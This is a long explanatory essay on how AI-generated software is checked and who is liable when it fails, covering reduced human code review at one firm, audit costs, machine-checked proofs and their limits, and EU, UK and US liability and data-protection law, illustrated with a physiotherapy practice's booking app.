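*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what happens in an ordinary company. It covers 802 developers at a business software firm whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The average number of proposed changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the typical change nearly doubled in size. The firm's total number of changes rose 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled.

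The firm coped mainly by having people review less of the code.

| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all changes without comment, both before and after. A reviewer who leaves no comment may have read the change carefully or not at all, so the figures can't show how many of these approvals were the rubber-stamping that Monperrus predicts.

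Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code. If people had been catching many serious faults that the automated reviewers missed, these figures would probably have shown some sign of it.

Many problems never lead to a revert, though. A developer reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. A missing access rule that nobody has noticed therefore produces no revert. People have less reason to revert when an agent can write a repair in minutes. He and colleagues accept that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or the long-term cost of maintaining the code. Their study also ended in April 2026,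 soon after the steepest rise in output, so problems that develop slowly had little time to appear.

The number of reverts can also grow while their share of changes stays steady. If 20 of 1,000 changes are reverts one month and 40 of 2,000 are a year later, the share is still 2%, but users have encountered twice as many bad changes. At the firm, reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold while output per developer rose 1.8-fold. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than new features or maintenance work. The researchers couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI.

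So either the firm dropped human review that was adding little, or it is accumulating faults that nobody has found yet. The revert figures are consistent with both. Outsiders could help settle this by inspecting random samples of changes from before and after the goal was set, as thoroughly as Fagan's teams did. The firm also had professional engineers throughout, even if they were reading less, so its experience is weak evidence about an app that no engineer has ever seen.

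### What an independent audit costs and covers

Suppose the booking app has 5,000 lines and an engineer charges £100 an hour to check it. At the same reading speeds of 150 to 400 lines an hour, one reading would take about 12.5 to 33 hours and cost about £1,250 to £3,300. Attacking a copy, writing a report and checking the repairs would cost extra. In the earlier example the app saved the practice £2,000 a year, so a full audit could easily cost more than a year's savings.

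A narrower audit would be much better value. The code that handles logins and permissions might come to 500 lines, which takes a little over three hours to read at the slower speed. The engineer could spend a few more hours examining the database settings and packages and attacking a copy of the app, and finish in a day for about £800. The physiotherapist can reduce the cost further by handing over the 60 answers, the list of bookings with known results, and any of a model's findings that the earlier tests didn't settle. An owner who sends a programmer the whole app and asks "Is this safe?" is acting much like the junior engineers Willison has complained about, who give their colleagues huge untested changes and expect code review to deal with the rest.

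A narrow audit leaves most of the code unread. It might find that strangers can't open the notes and still miss a fault that attaches a note to the wrong patient. The physiotherapist should therefore ask the engineer to state in writing what they examined, and whether that included the settings of the live database or only the code.

Repairing faults may take longer than finding them. In September 2026, Willison and Alex Garcia used three models to audit Datasette, Willison's program for publishing databases. The models helped them find some very subtle bugs, and the two then spent almost a week on the repairs. For most faults, one wrote a test that exposed the fault and the other wrote the fix, so both saw it. They were experts, and Willison already knew the program well. An agent could write the repairs to the booking app more cheaply, but the engineer would still have to test them. Moltbook's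 first two rounds of repairs left its users' posts open to strangers.

There may be enough experts for narrow audits of the riskiest apps. Lovable has reported more than 60 million projects. If 1% of them hold other people's private information and each audit takes eight hours, the work comes to 4.8 million hours, or about 2,800 specialists working for a year, which may be feasible for a large industry. But owners keep changing their apps, and if each app needed a new audit every month, the work would take about 34,000 specialists.

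An audit stays useful for longer if the engineer also writes tests that can be rerun. The 60 questions about who may do what can become a script that sends the forbidden requests to a copy of the app after every change. If the new waiting list lets one patient open another's notes through a route the script covers, the physiotherapist will find out that evening without paying anyone to read the code. The engineer would still have to write another test for any route added after the audit, such as one for a new export button.

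## What a machine-checked proof guarantees

The engineer's script can send thousands of forbidden requests to the booking app, but it shows only how the app handled those requests. A machine-checked proof can cover every possible request. It is a mathematical argument that code has a stated property, and a computer checks each step. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) explains that testing makes claims about cases that exist, while a proof makes a claim about all cases.

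Testing cannot cover every possible input, even for a program that takes only sixteen characters. If each character is one byte, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10²² years. A proof can cover them all without trying any, in the same way that school algebra shows that (n + 1)² = n² + 2n + 1 for every number n.

People or models write machine-checked proofs in a language like Rocq or Lean. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this suits language models well, because when a model invents a step, the kernel rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would prefer such a proof to human review of generated code. Model reviewers may share a blind spot, but the kernel's check doesn't depend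 on any model's opinion, or on who or what wrote the code or the proof.

### A rule against double bookings

Suppose the physiotherapist wants a guarantee that no therapist ever has two patients at once. The rule says that for any two different bookings of one therapist, one ends before or when the other starts:

for all bookings a and b: if a ≠ b and therapist(a) = therapist(b), then end(a) ≤ start(b) or end(b) ≤ start(a)

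The proof shows that the diary obeys the rule at the start and that nothing the app does can break it:

1. An empty diary contains no two bookings, so it obeys the rule.
2. The app adds a booking only after comparing it with all of that therapist's existing bookings and finding no overlap. Any pair in the new diary is either an old pair, which already obeyed the rule, or includes the new booking, which the app has just checked.
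3. Cancelling a booking can't create an overlap.
4. The diary therefore obeys the rule after any number of bookings and cancellations, in any order.

If the app also lets patients move appointments and the agent's code doesn't check the new time against the other appointments, the proof fails at that point, even if nobody thought to test a moved appointment.

Step 2 assumes that the app handles one booking at a time. If two patients confirm in the same second, the app may check both requests before it stores either, find the slot free both times and accept both. *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) describes a similar fault in a stock-keeping program. A model checker, which explores the possible orders of events, found a sequence that let two callers both reserve the last item. A separate proof confirmed the program's arithmetic rule. Both results concerned simplified models of the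 program, so neither was a proof about its actual Java code.

Even a correct proof about the real code would guarantee only what the formula covers. The formula doesn't cover treatment notes, so an app that shows them to strangers can satisfy it. An app that refuses every booking satisfies it too, so the physiotherapist also needs a rule that the app must accept a request for a free slot.

The formula doesn't define a booking either. If the database keeps cancelled appointments and the formula counts them, the app has to leave every cancelled slot empty. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the stored times are right. Suppose a patient on holiday in Spain books a 10:00 appointment in London and the app stores it in Spanish time, as 11:00. Another patient can then book 10:00. The proof still holds because the stored times don't overlap, but both patients arrive at 10:00.

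### From one kernel to 123 libraries

For a long time such proofs were too expensive for almost all ordinary software. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. Kernel here means the core program that controls what other programs on a computer can do. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the team behind seL4, puts the whole project, including design and programming, at about 25 person-years and thinks it could repeat the work in under 10.

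In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, reported proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the project as evidence that proofs no longer require years of expert effort. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

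The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watches for crashes. Each test already contains code that passes an input to the library, so the researchers could turn the test's expected result into a property to prove. The property was that, for any input under 64 MB, the program would finish normally, without crashing, causing a memory error or failing an assertion, which is a check that programmers have written into the code. Claude wrote proofs of this property for 239 tests, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

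OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian account of the project, gives the length of the proofs as about 180 million lines, while Keles gives it as a billion. Either is too long for anyone to read, but people don't need to read the proofs because a kernel checks the steps.

The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, are compiled for the RISC-V processor design, and run in a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET notes that they leave out faults caused by several threads running at once, code that a program loads while it runs, and misbehaving hardware. Claude also had to repair some libraries first, and a proof about a repaired library doesn't protect someone still running the old version.

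The comparison with seL4 is also less direct than it looks. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification describes "and nothing more" (Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*). Most of the new proofs establish only that programs don't crash, a much weaker property that takes almost no thought to state. The cost has still fallen enormously, but partly because the new proofs establish less.

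The weaker property would be of little use for the booking app, because the app doesn't crash when it sends one patient's notes to another. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and reports that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Trying to prove code correct can expose bugs even if the proof is never finished. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading structured text, that let certain inputs overrun the computer's memory. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. Cherny had a model translate part of Anthropic's software into Lean and got 16 sets of fixes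 from a couple of short requests. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run doesn't yet show that the code is correct.

### Where verified programs have failed

In April 2026 a programmer tested lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then told the agent to look for faults. The agent ran more than 105 million fuzz tests over about 19 hours.

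It found no memory errors in the program's own code, an impressive result, since such errors have troubled ordinary compression software for decades. But it found two faults elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could be marked as containing several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to set aside enough memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. The proofs relied on this code being correct, but given a large enough number, it reserved about 23 bytes and then let the program write far more.

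Earlier tests of CompCert, a verified compiler, showed the same pattern. Researchers found no bugs in the verified stages that optimize code, but found some in an unverified stage that prepares code for those stages. Keles adds that seL4 has also had bugs, despite extensive expert scrutiny.

Engineers can reduce such failures by assuming less. If they prove something about a program's source code, they also have to trust the compiler. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this by working on the compiled programs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers the whole run of a compiled Linux program on x86, a processor family much more widely used than RISC-V. Keles welcomes this approach but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, because someone still has to check the models of the processor and of Linux. He wants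 people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to say which properties of which program they have verified.

By that standard, the physiotherapist would learn almost nothing from the claim "the booking app is verified." A useful claim, and one a non-programmer can mostly understand, would be "No two stored bookings for the same therapist overlap, if the database handles one booking at a time."

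### Proofs for people who don't read them

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline called FORGE that lets developers benefit from formal checks without reading any formal mathematics. They aimed it at safety-critical software, for which vibe coding alone supplies none of the evidence that certification requires. It works roughly like this:

1. People write a numbered list of requirements.
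2. Claude writes a program in Java, using only a restricted set of programming constructs.
3. Other software extracts a model of the program's modes, such as "moving" and "turning", and of what makes it switch between them.
4. Three different checkers look for faults, such as a broken condition on a switch between modes or a mode in which the program gets stuck.
5. The pipeline turns each failure into an instruction for Claude's next attempt.

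The researchers tried it on controllers for a small ground robot (23 requirements), an underwater vehicle (51) and a robot that searches for chemical leaks (81). All 15 runs, five per controller, passed every check within two or three rounds. In another 15 runs, Claude saw compiler and model-extraction errors but not the checkers' results, and every program failed at least one checker.

Wei and colleagues also report that none of Claude's 30 single attempts passed, but at least 20 of them had errors that don't show the controller was unsafe. All ten programs for the chemical detector failed to compile, and all ten for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a word reserved by the tools. A second attempt can easily fix these errors.

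Some of FORGE's early passes were empty because the software that wrote the statements to prove had produced just "true", which any checker accepts. The researchers strengthened the statements and added a check for empty ones. A developer who never looks at the formal statements could not have noticed the problem.

A harder problem is that FORGE derives many of the statements to be proved from the generated code. If Claude's code made the robot turn at the wrong distance from an obstacle, the derived statement could contain the same wrong distance, and the proof would still succeed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of requirements with code catches missing features but not incorrect ones. They also haven't proved that the extracted model behaves like the Java program, and they say an engineer should review the results.

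Mitchell and Shaaban (2025), in *Position*, proposed an approach closer to ordinary vibe coding. They argue that a user's requests pile up over a long project and begin to conflict, and that models tend to follow the latest request at the expense of consistency. They want a second system, running beside the coding agent, that would turn the user's requests into formal rules, check the code against them after each change and report any failures to the agent. Users would see each rule in plain language and could approve it, reject it or ask for changes.

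Their prototype does much less. It looks for four patterns in TypeScript, a common language for web apps, and relies on the compiler to check them. In their example, a model adds the statuses "shipped" and "cancelled" to an online shop. One part of the program has no instructions for shipped orders, so they don't display properly. Another has none for cancelled orders, so the screen can show a cancellation that never happened. The prototype adds a line that stops the program from compiling until every status has instructions. This would help if the physiotherapist's agent added a "waiting list" status without updating the text-message reminders, but it wouldn't show that the new reminders were right.

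### Whether the formula says what people want

Trustworthy Systems warns that formal proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". No further proof can solve this problem, because such a proof would need a formal statement of what the physiotherapist means, and somebody would still have to judge whether that statement matches what she or he means.

Models have made judging the formal statements a larger share of the work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes putting a cryptography paper into Lean, and reports that the main bottleneck for people was checking that the definitions and theorem statements matched the paper. Claude's versions worked but were hard to read, and the team spent most of its time revising them. The team members were specialists with a precise paper to compare against, whereas the physiotherapist has neither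 their training nor a paper.

A plain-language summary, as Mitchell and Shaaban suggest, is the easiest thing to show a non-specialist. They cite VeriPlan, a system in which users approve logical rules in ordinary language and decide how strictly to enforce each one, and say that taking part in verification increases users' trust. More trust helps only if users also reject the wrong rules. A summary can also hide a mistake in the formula. "No therapist has two bookings at once" fairly describes the formula whether or not it counts cancelled bookings.

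Concrete examples make that kind of mistake easier to see. A program can evaluate the formula for a particular diary, and the physiotherapist can say what the practice wants. The table uses the formula above, assuming that the formula counts cancelled bookings and that the practice has taken on a second therapist.

| Diary | Formula | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:45, then 10:45–11:15 | Allows | Wants |
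| 10:00–10:45 and 10:30–11:00 | Forbids | Doesn't want |
| 10:00–10:45 (cancelled) and 10:00–10:30 | Forbids | Wants |
| A booking during the Thursday home visits | Allows | Doesn't want |
| Two therapists at 10:00 with one treatment room | Allows | Doesn't want |

The physiotherapist could find all three disagreements without reading the formula. The middle column comes from a calculation, so a model can't misdescribe the formula there. One developer tool, yamafaktory's *Formal*, already does part of this. It searches for cases that break rules an agent has written in Lean. Given the false claim that reversing a list never changes it, the tool returns the list 0, 1 as a counterexample. It can also run the real code and its formal model and compare the results, but only on inputs that somebody has listed.

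The examples help only if they include the doubtful cases. A tool could choose examples by having a model write several versions of a rule and then searching for diaries on which the versions disagree. If one version counts cancelled bookings and another ignores them, each diary the search finds will contain a cancelled booking, and the physiotherapist will be asked whether it counts. But if every version leaves out the home visits, no example will include them.

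It is unclear how well any of this would work for people without training. Mitchell and Shaaban didn't measure how well users judged the rules in their prototype. The experiment in which programmers correctly judged only 49% of the wrong test assertions is discouraging, because they were professionals judging much simpler statements. But they were reading code, while the physiotherapist would be answering questions about appointments.

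The practice could test the formula against old records by typing in last year's paper diary and checking whether the formula forbids anything that actually happened. A single cancelled appointment whose slot went to another patient would expose the mistake. Anthropic's project included a larger check of this kind. Claude wrote a program to run part of the Python language, with a proof that it followed a formal description of Python. OpenNET reports that the researchers compared Claude's program with the standard version of Python on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known exceptions. The practice can't check the booking app's privacy rules this way, because the old diary doesn't list the people who should never have seen it.

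For privacy, a platform's engineers could write the rule once and use it for every app that holds personal records:

for every request r and every note n: if the app shows n in reply to r, then the person who sent r has permission to read n

Specialists could spend weeks checking this statement, since thousands of owners would share the cost. The physiotherapist would still have to decide who has permission by answering the same yes-or-no questions the engineer asked during the audit, such as whether the receptionist may read the notes. The platform would also need to model the database and its access rules accurately, because a proof that covered only the app's pages would miss requests that a stranger sends straight to the database.

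A formula can also go out of date. In another of Eisele's examples, a rule about shopping carts changed from 30 days to 90 in the design document. The old tests still passed because nobody had updated them, and every requirement was still linked to the code. The same could happen to a proof. Suppose the physiotherapist decides that patients must cancel 48 hours ahead instead of 24, and the agent updates the written requirements but neither the code nor the formula. The kernel will still accept the proof, and the physiotherapist will find out only when a patient cancels 30 hours before an appointment and the software treats it as on time.

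## Who answers when generated software fails

Tests, audits and proofs all miss some faults, so generated software will sometimes harm people however carefully its makers check it. Many people therefore think it matters most that a person or company approves the software and has to pay if it fails. They think it matters less whether an engineer, a model or nobody read the code, because whoever has to pay will want checks that work.

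In October 2026, Seemann made part of this case by imagining a company where nobody looks at the code, but whose software has fewer faults than human programmers would produce. Most of the faults that still reach users do harm that can be corrected, such as a wrong discount, but a few can kill, as a radiation machine did when it gave patients overdoses. If such a case reaches court, the person who approved the release may say that a model wrote the bug. Seemann's imaginary judge replies, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you." Seemann doesn't claim this would be fair. Individual developers took the blame in Volkswagen's emissions scandal, and he expects courts to assign responsibility in ways that may have little to do with how the software was made.

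Courts have refused to let companies blame their AI systems. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers. Schneier thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace their staff with AI to escape liability.

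Both cases concerned what an AI system told people, not faults in code it wrote. But if Google can't expect users to check a short summary, a platform may find it hard to argue that a physiotherapist should have checked 5,000 lines of code.

### What a duty to pay changes

In the earlier calculation, the booking app saved the practice £2,000 a year, while a 3% yearly chance of a leak cost the patients an expected £3,000. If the practice had to compensate them in full, it would expect to lose £1,000 a year. If an £800 audit cut the chance of a leak to 1%, the practice would expect to gain £200 in the first year after paying for the audit. The physiotherapist would then have a financial reason of their own to hire the engineer.

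This works only if the practice would really pay. Suppose it could raise just £20,000 before going bankrupt, and patients could trace only half of all leaks to the app. The expected payment would be:

0.03 × 0.5 × £20,000 = £300

The app would again look profitable, by £1,700 a year, although patients would still face £3,000 of expected harm. Tracing may also be harder than assumed, since nobody can tell from a stolen phone number where it was taken from.

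Holding someone liable also doesn't reveal faults in the software. A physiotherapist who fears a lawsuit knows no more about the database's access rules than one who doesn't, and the fear helps only if it leads them to pay someone who understands those rules. Compensation comes after the harm, and although it can replace a patient's lost wages, it can't make a treatment note private again.

Seemann expects people to take the risk of relying on generated software. He points to Tesla's driver-assistance system, which the Danish traffic authority approved in June 2026 on condition that the driver stays responsible for the car. The driver can still stop watching the road after enough uneventful trips, just as Willison gradually stopped reading every line of code.

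### People who sign for code they didn't write

The Linux kernel runs on a large share of the world's servers, and the project's written rules make the person who submits generated code fully responsible for it. Contributors certify each change with a "Signed-off-by" line that gives their name. Under the project's guidance on coding assistants, an AI agent must not add this line, and the person who submits the change must review all the generated code and sign it.

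Under the rule, maintainers know whom to ask about a change, and they can stop accepting work from someone whose changes keep causing trouble. But the signer isn't answerable to the software's users. The kernel's licence disclaims all warranties, so someone who loses data to a faulty change shouldn't expect the signer to pay. The rule works partly because signers can read code and other experts examine what they submit.

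Without such conditions, a signature may mean very little. Charpentier (2026), in *Vibe Coding and the Next Silent Cyber Risk*, warns insurers that human approval may be a rubber stamp. Charpentier borrows the social scientist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could hardly control. An insurer should ask whether the approver had the time, competence, authority and tools to challenge the model's output. The physiotherapist had full authority over the booking app and perhaps enough time, but lacked the competence and the tools.

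### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* on liability for defective products (2024) goes further than most laws in requiring payment regardless of who checked what. If a defective product harms someone, the manufacturer has to pay compensation even if it was careful. The Directive counts software as a product, and according to its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start), this includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet. It applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May changed the date from 9 December.)

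Suppose the practice were in Munich and published the booking app on 10 December. The physiotherapist would count as a "manufacturer" no matter how much of the work the agent did, because the Directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it or develops it for their own use. The Directive covers only commercial activity, but that can include free products, and patients use the booking page as customers of a business.

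The Directive could cover even a tool that never leaves the business that built it, because it also applies to a product first used in the course of a commercial activity, even if nobody has supplied it to anyone. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian business owner who builds tools with Claude Code, assumes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the ones nobody else uses fall outside the new rules, but this may be wrong.

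A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as the law requires. Injured people can claim only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes

If the app attaches a note to the wrong name and the wrong exercise injures a patient just out of surgery, the patient can claim compensation. If the app deletes all 400 treatment notes, the practice can't claim for the loss, because it uses the data professionally. If strangers read the notes, the patients probably have no claim under the Directive. Its recitals distinguish the destruction of data from leaks and state that privacy infringements should not by themselves trigger liability. Broken access control,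 which affected 64% of the apps in the audit of 200, therefore falls mostly outside Europe's main law on defective software. A patient who became clinically depressed after a leak might have a claim for personal injury, but no court has yet decided this under the new rules.

### Proof and excuses

An injured patient has to prove that the app was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The European Union's directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the app was defective if the manufacturer refuses or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient may need to show only that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but one who can't read the code would struggle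 to do so.

The physiotherapist couldn't escape liability by saying that they had no way to find the fault. A manufacturer has a defence if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the fault, but any competent engineer could have found this one.

The physiotherapist also couldn't avoid liability by showing that the app was sound when it went live if a later update under their control introduced the fault. A manufacturer that can still update its software is liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. It owes the injured person just as much if an attacker contributed to the harm, and no contract can limit that liability.

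The platform might be liable too. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the product's manufacturer if the component makes the product defective, and the platform's login service could be such a component. The liability of the model's developer is less clear. The recitals of the European Union's Directive treat "the mere source code of software" as information, which is not a product, so the developer could argue that it supplied no product. It could also use the defence for component makers whose customer's design or instructions caused the fault, and point to a request for online booking that never mentioned privacy. Both arguments seem possible because the Directive was not written with this division of work in mind.

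Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist's package makes the booking app dangerous, an injured patient can claim from the physiotherapist but not from the hobbyist. This could matter often, because agents may add many outside packages to an app, and its owner would be liable for harm caused by any of them. Januschewsky doubts, probably rightly, that the exemption covers a free tool that a company offers on its own website.

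Governments still have to turn the Directive into national law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three of the 27 member states had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky. A patient in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private practice. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), Nicolas expects that even in Germany it won't be clear which software faults lead to compensation until courts issue the first judgments.

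### A duty to report attacks

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. Most of these requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) notes that this duty also covers products that reach the market before the main rules apply.

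A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The deadlines start only once the manufacturer learns of the attack, so they do little for users of an app whose owner would never notice one.

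The Act would probably cover a booking app that patients install on their phones. It may not cover a page they open in a browser, because it regulates products and not websites in general. Where the Act applies, it could also help injured patients win compensation. Under the Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered.

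### Negligence and fitness for purpose in Britain and America

The new Directive doesn't apply to a practice in London. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes producers liable without fault, but it doesn't mention software, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers programs that people download or use online. An injured patient would more likely sue for negligence and would have to show that the physiotherapist failed to take reasonable care.

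The English case *Wells v Cooper* (1958) suggests how a court might judge an amateur programmer. A householder had fitted a door handle himself, and it came off in the hand of a visitor, who fell and was hurt. The Court of Appeal held the householder to the standard of a reasonably competent carpenter, though not of a professional working for pay, and found that he had met it. But the court added that some work is so specialised, and so dangerous if done badly, that an ordinary person would be negligent to attempt it instead of hiring an expert.

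This is close to the view that reliance should depend on the stakes. A vibe-coded packing list is like the door handle, and a program that sets radiation doses is clearly work for experts. The booking app is between them, and a patient's lawyer could use the figures on access faults to argue that the physiotherapist should have hired someone.

Fitness for purpose has a narrower meaning in contract law than in engineering. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer buys from a trader must be of satisfactory quality and fit for any particular purpose the consumer has made known. The trader can't exclude these requirements by contract. But the patients don't pay for the booking page, and the physiotherapist uses the platform for business, so the rule gives neither of them much protection. Patients do pay for treatment, which the practice must provide with reasonable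 care and skill.

Courts can sometimes refuse to enforce a limit on liability against a business customer. The computer company ICL supplied St Albans council with a program for administering a local tax. The program overstated the number of taxpayers by nearly 3,000, so the council set the tax too low. The contract capped ICL's liability at £100,000, but the courts, including the Court of Appeal in 1996, refused to apply the cap because it was unreasonable for such a large and well-insured company. A physiotherapist could try the same argument against a platform if English law governs the contract.

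In the United States, the law on sales of goods normally adds an implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. It adds another if the seller knows that the buyer needs them for a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgement. The words "as is" usually remove both. Courts have differed over whether these rules cover software. An injured patient could sue for negligence, but most states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so an owner who has only lost money usually has to rely on the contract.

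### What the platforms promise

Stanford Law School's commentary on StrongDM's software factory finds the contracts for AI-built products almost identical to those that software companies have used for decades. The contracts provide the product "as is" and limit what the customer can recover. Companies are now applying clauses they wrote for human-written, human-reviewed software to software that nobody has read.

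AI companies use similar clauses for the tools that write the code. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms capped its liability at $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms had the same $100 minimum but counted only six months of payments. Lovable similarly said of CVE-2025-48757 that customers accept responsibility for protecting their apps' data.

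Suppose a platform charges the physiotherapist £25 a month and caps its liability at a year's fees. If a leak does £100,000 of harm and the cap is enforceable, the practice can recover at most £300 from the platform. The patients never agreed to the platform's terms, so they can pursue the practice for their full loss. They may also have claims against the platform, but the practice is much easier to find.

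The Stanford commentary also argues that customers can't make sense of an honest account of how a company built its software. A vendor could say that agents wrote the code, other agents tested it against copies of the customer's services, and the results passed a threshold. But no industry standard defines an adequate score, and no procurement checklist covers whether the agents that build and the agents that test tend to miss the same faults.

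The commentary suggests that a confident vendor might offer a warranty tied to test results, though it says nobody had yet done so. For the booking app, the platform could promise that every attack on a published list failed on the day the app went live, and pay compensation if one of them would have worked. The physiotherapist could understand most of the promise, and the platform would have a reason to keep the list up to date. But investors might see the warranty as taking on liability voluntarily, which the commentary gives as one reason the old disclaimers survive.

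In the EU, the manufacturer is liable for physical injuries whether or not anyone reviewed the code, so the commentary overstates the problem when it says that nobody knows who is liable for software that no person has reviewed. The uncertainty is mostly about how the compensation is then divided between the owner, the platform and the model's developer.

### When the notes leak

Data-protection law covers the harm that product liability mostly leaves out. Under the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the physiotherapist is the "controller" of the patients' data, because the practice decides why and how to use them. A platform that stores the data on the practice's behalf is a "processor", with security duties of its own. The physiotherapist keeps the controller's duties even if the app is vibe-coded.

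Those duties begin before anything goes wrong. The practice needs security appropriate to the risk, which is high because health data get special protection. It also needs a contract with each processor. It must assess the dangers in advance for any processing likely to put people at high risk. The list of 60 questions about who may do what would be a good start on that assessment, but the physiotherapist published the app without one.

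If the notes leak, the practice normally has 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify the data-protection regulator. If the leak puts patients at high risk, as exposed treatment notes may well do, the practice must also tell them without undue delay. The log the engineer asked about would show which patients to tell.

Patients can claim for distress as well as financial loss. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach alone doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its security was appropriate. British courts may take that ruling into account but don't have to follow it. An engineer's report, a list of tests and a record of repairs would give a practice much stronger evidence in court than having tried the app for one evening.

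The table lists these routes for a practice in Britain. A loss to the practice might be a month of missed bookings or the cost of rebuilding the app.

| Who might pay | If a patient is injured | If patients' notes leak | If the practice loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Yes, if negligent | Yes, if security was inadequate | Bears the loss unless someone else must pay |
| The platform | Possibly, if its own service was at fault | Yes, if it broke its duties as processor | Usually only up to the cap in its terms |
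| The model's developer | Unsettled | Unlikely, unless it held the data | Little or nothing without a contract |
| A hired reviewer | Possibly, for a careless review | Possibly, for a careless review | Yes, if careless, up to any limit in the contract |

A hired reviewer promises reasonable care, not a faultless app. An engineer who agreed to examine the login code and database settings isn't at fault for missing a mistake in the reminders, so the written statement of what they examined also matters for liability. If the engineer overlooked a missing access rule that a competent engineer would have found, the practice should be able to recover some of its loss. Many engineers would insist on capping their liability, however, because an £800 fee is small compensation for taking on a £100,000 risk.

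### Medical software

Stricter rules apply to medical devices. In both the EU and Britain, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. An app that only takes bookings and stores notes usually doesn't qualify. If the physiotherapist asked the agent to add a button that reads the notes and recommends exercises, the app probably would qualify, so that one request could bring the practice under much stricter laws.

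EU rules let hospitals and other health institutions make devices for their own patients without the full approval that a commercial product needs. The institution must have a quality-management system, document the design, explain why no equivalent product on the market would do the job, and keep the device within the organisation. These rules would suit a hospital that wanted to develop something like the injection calculator, since it already has people who write such documents. A one-person practice may find it easier to buy a product.

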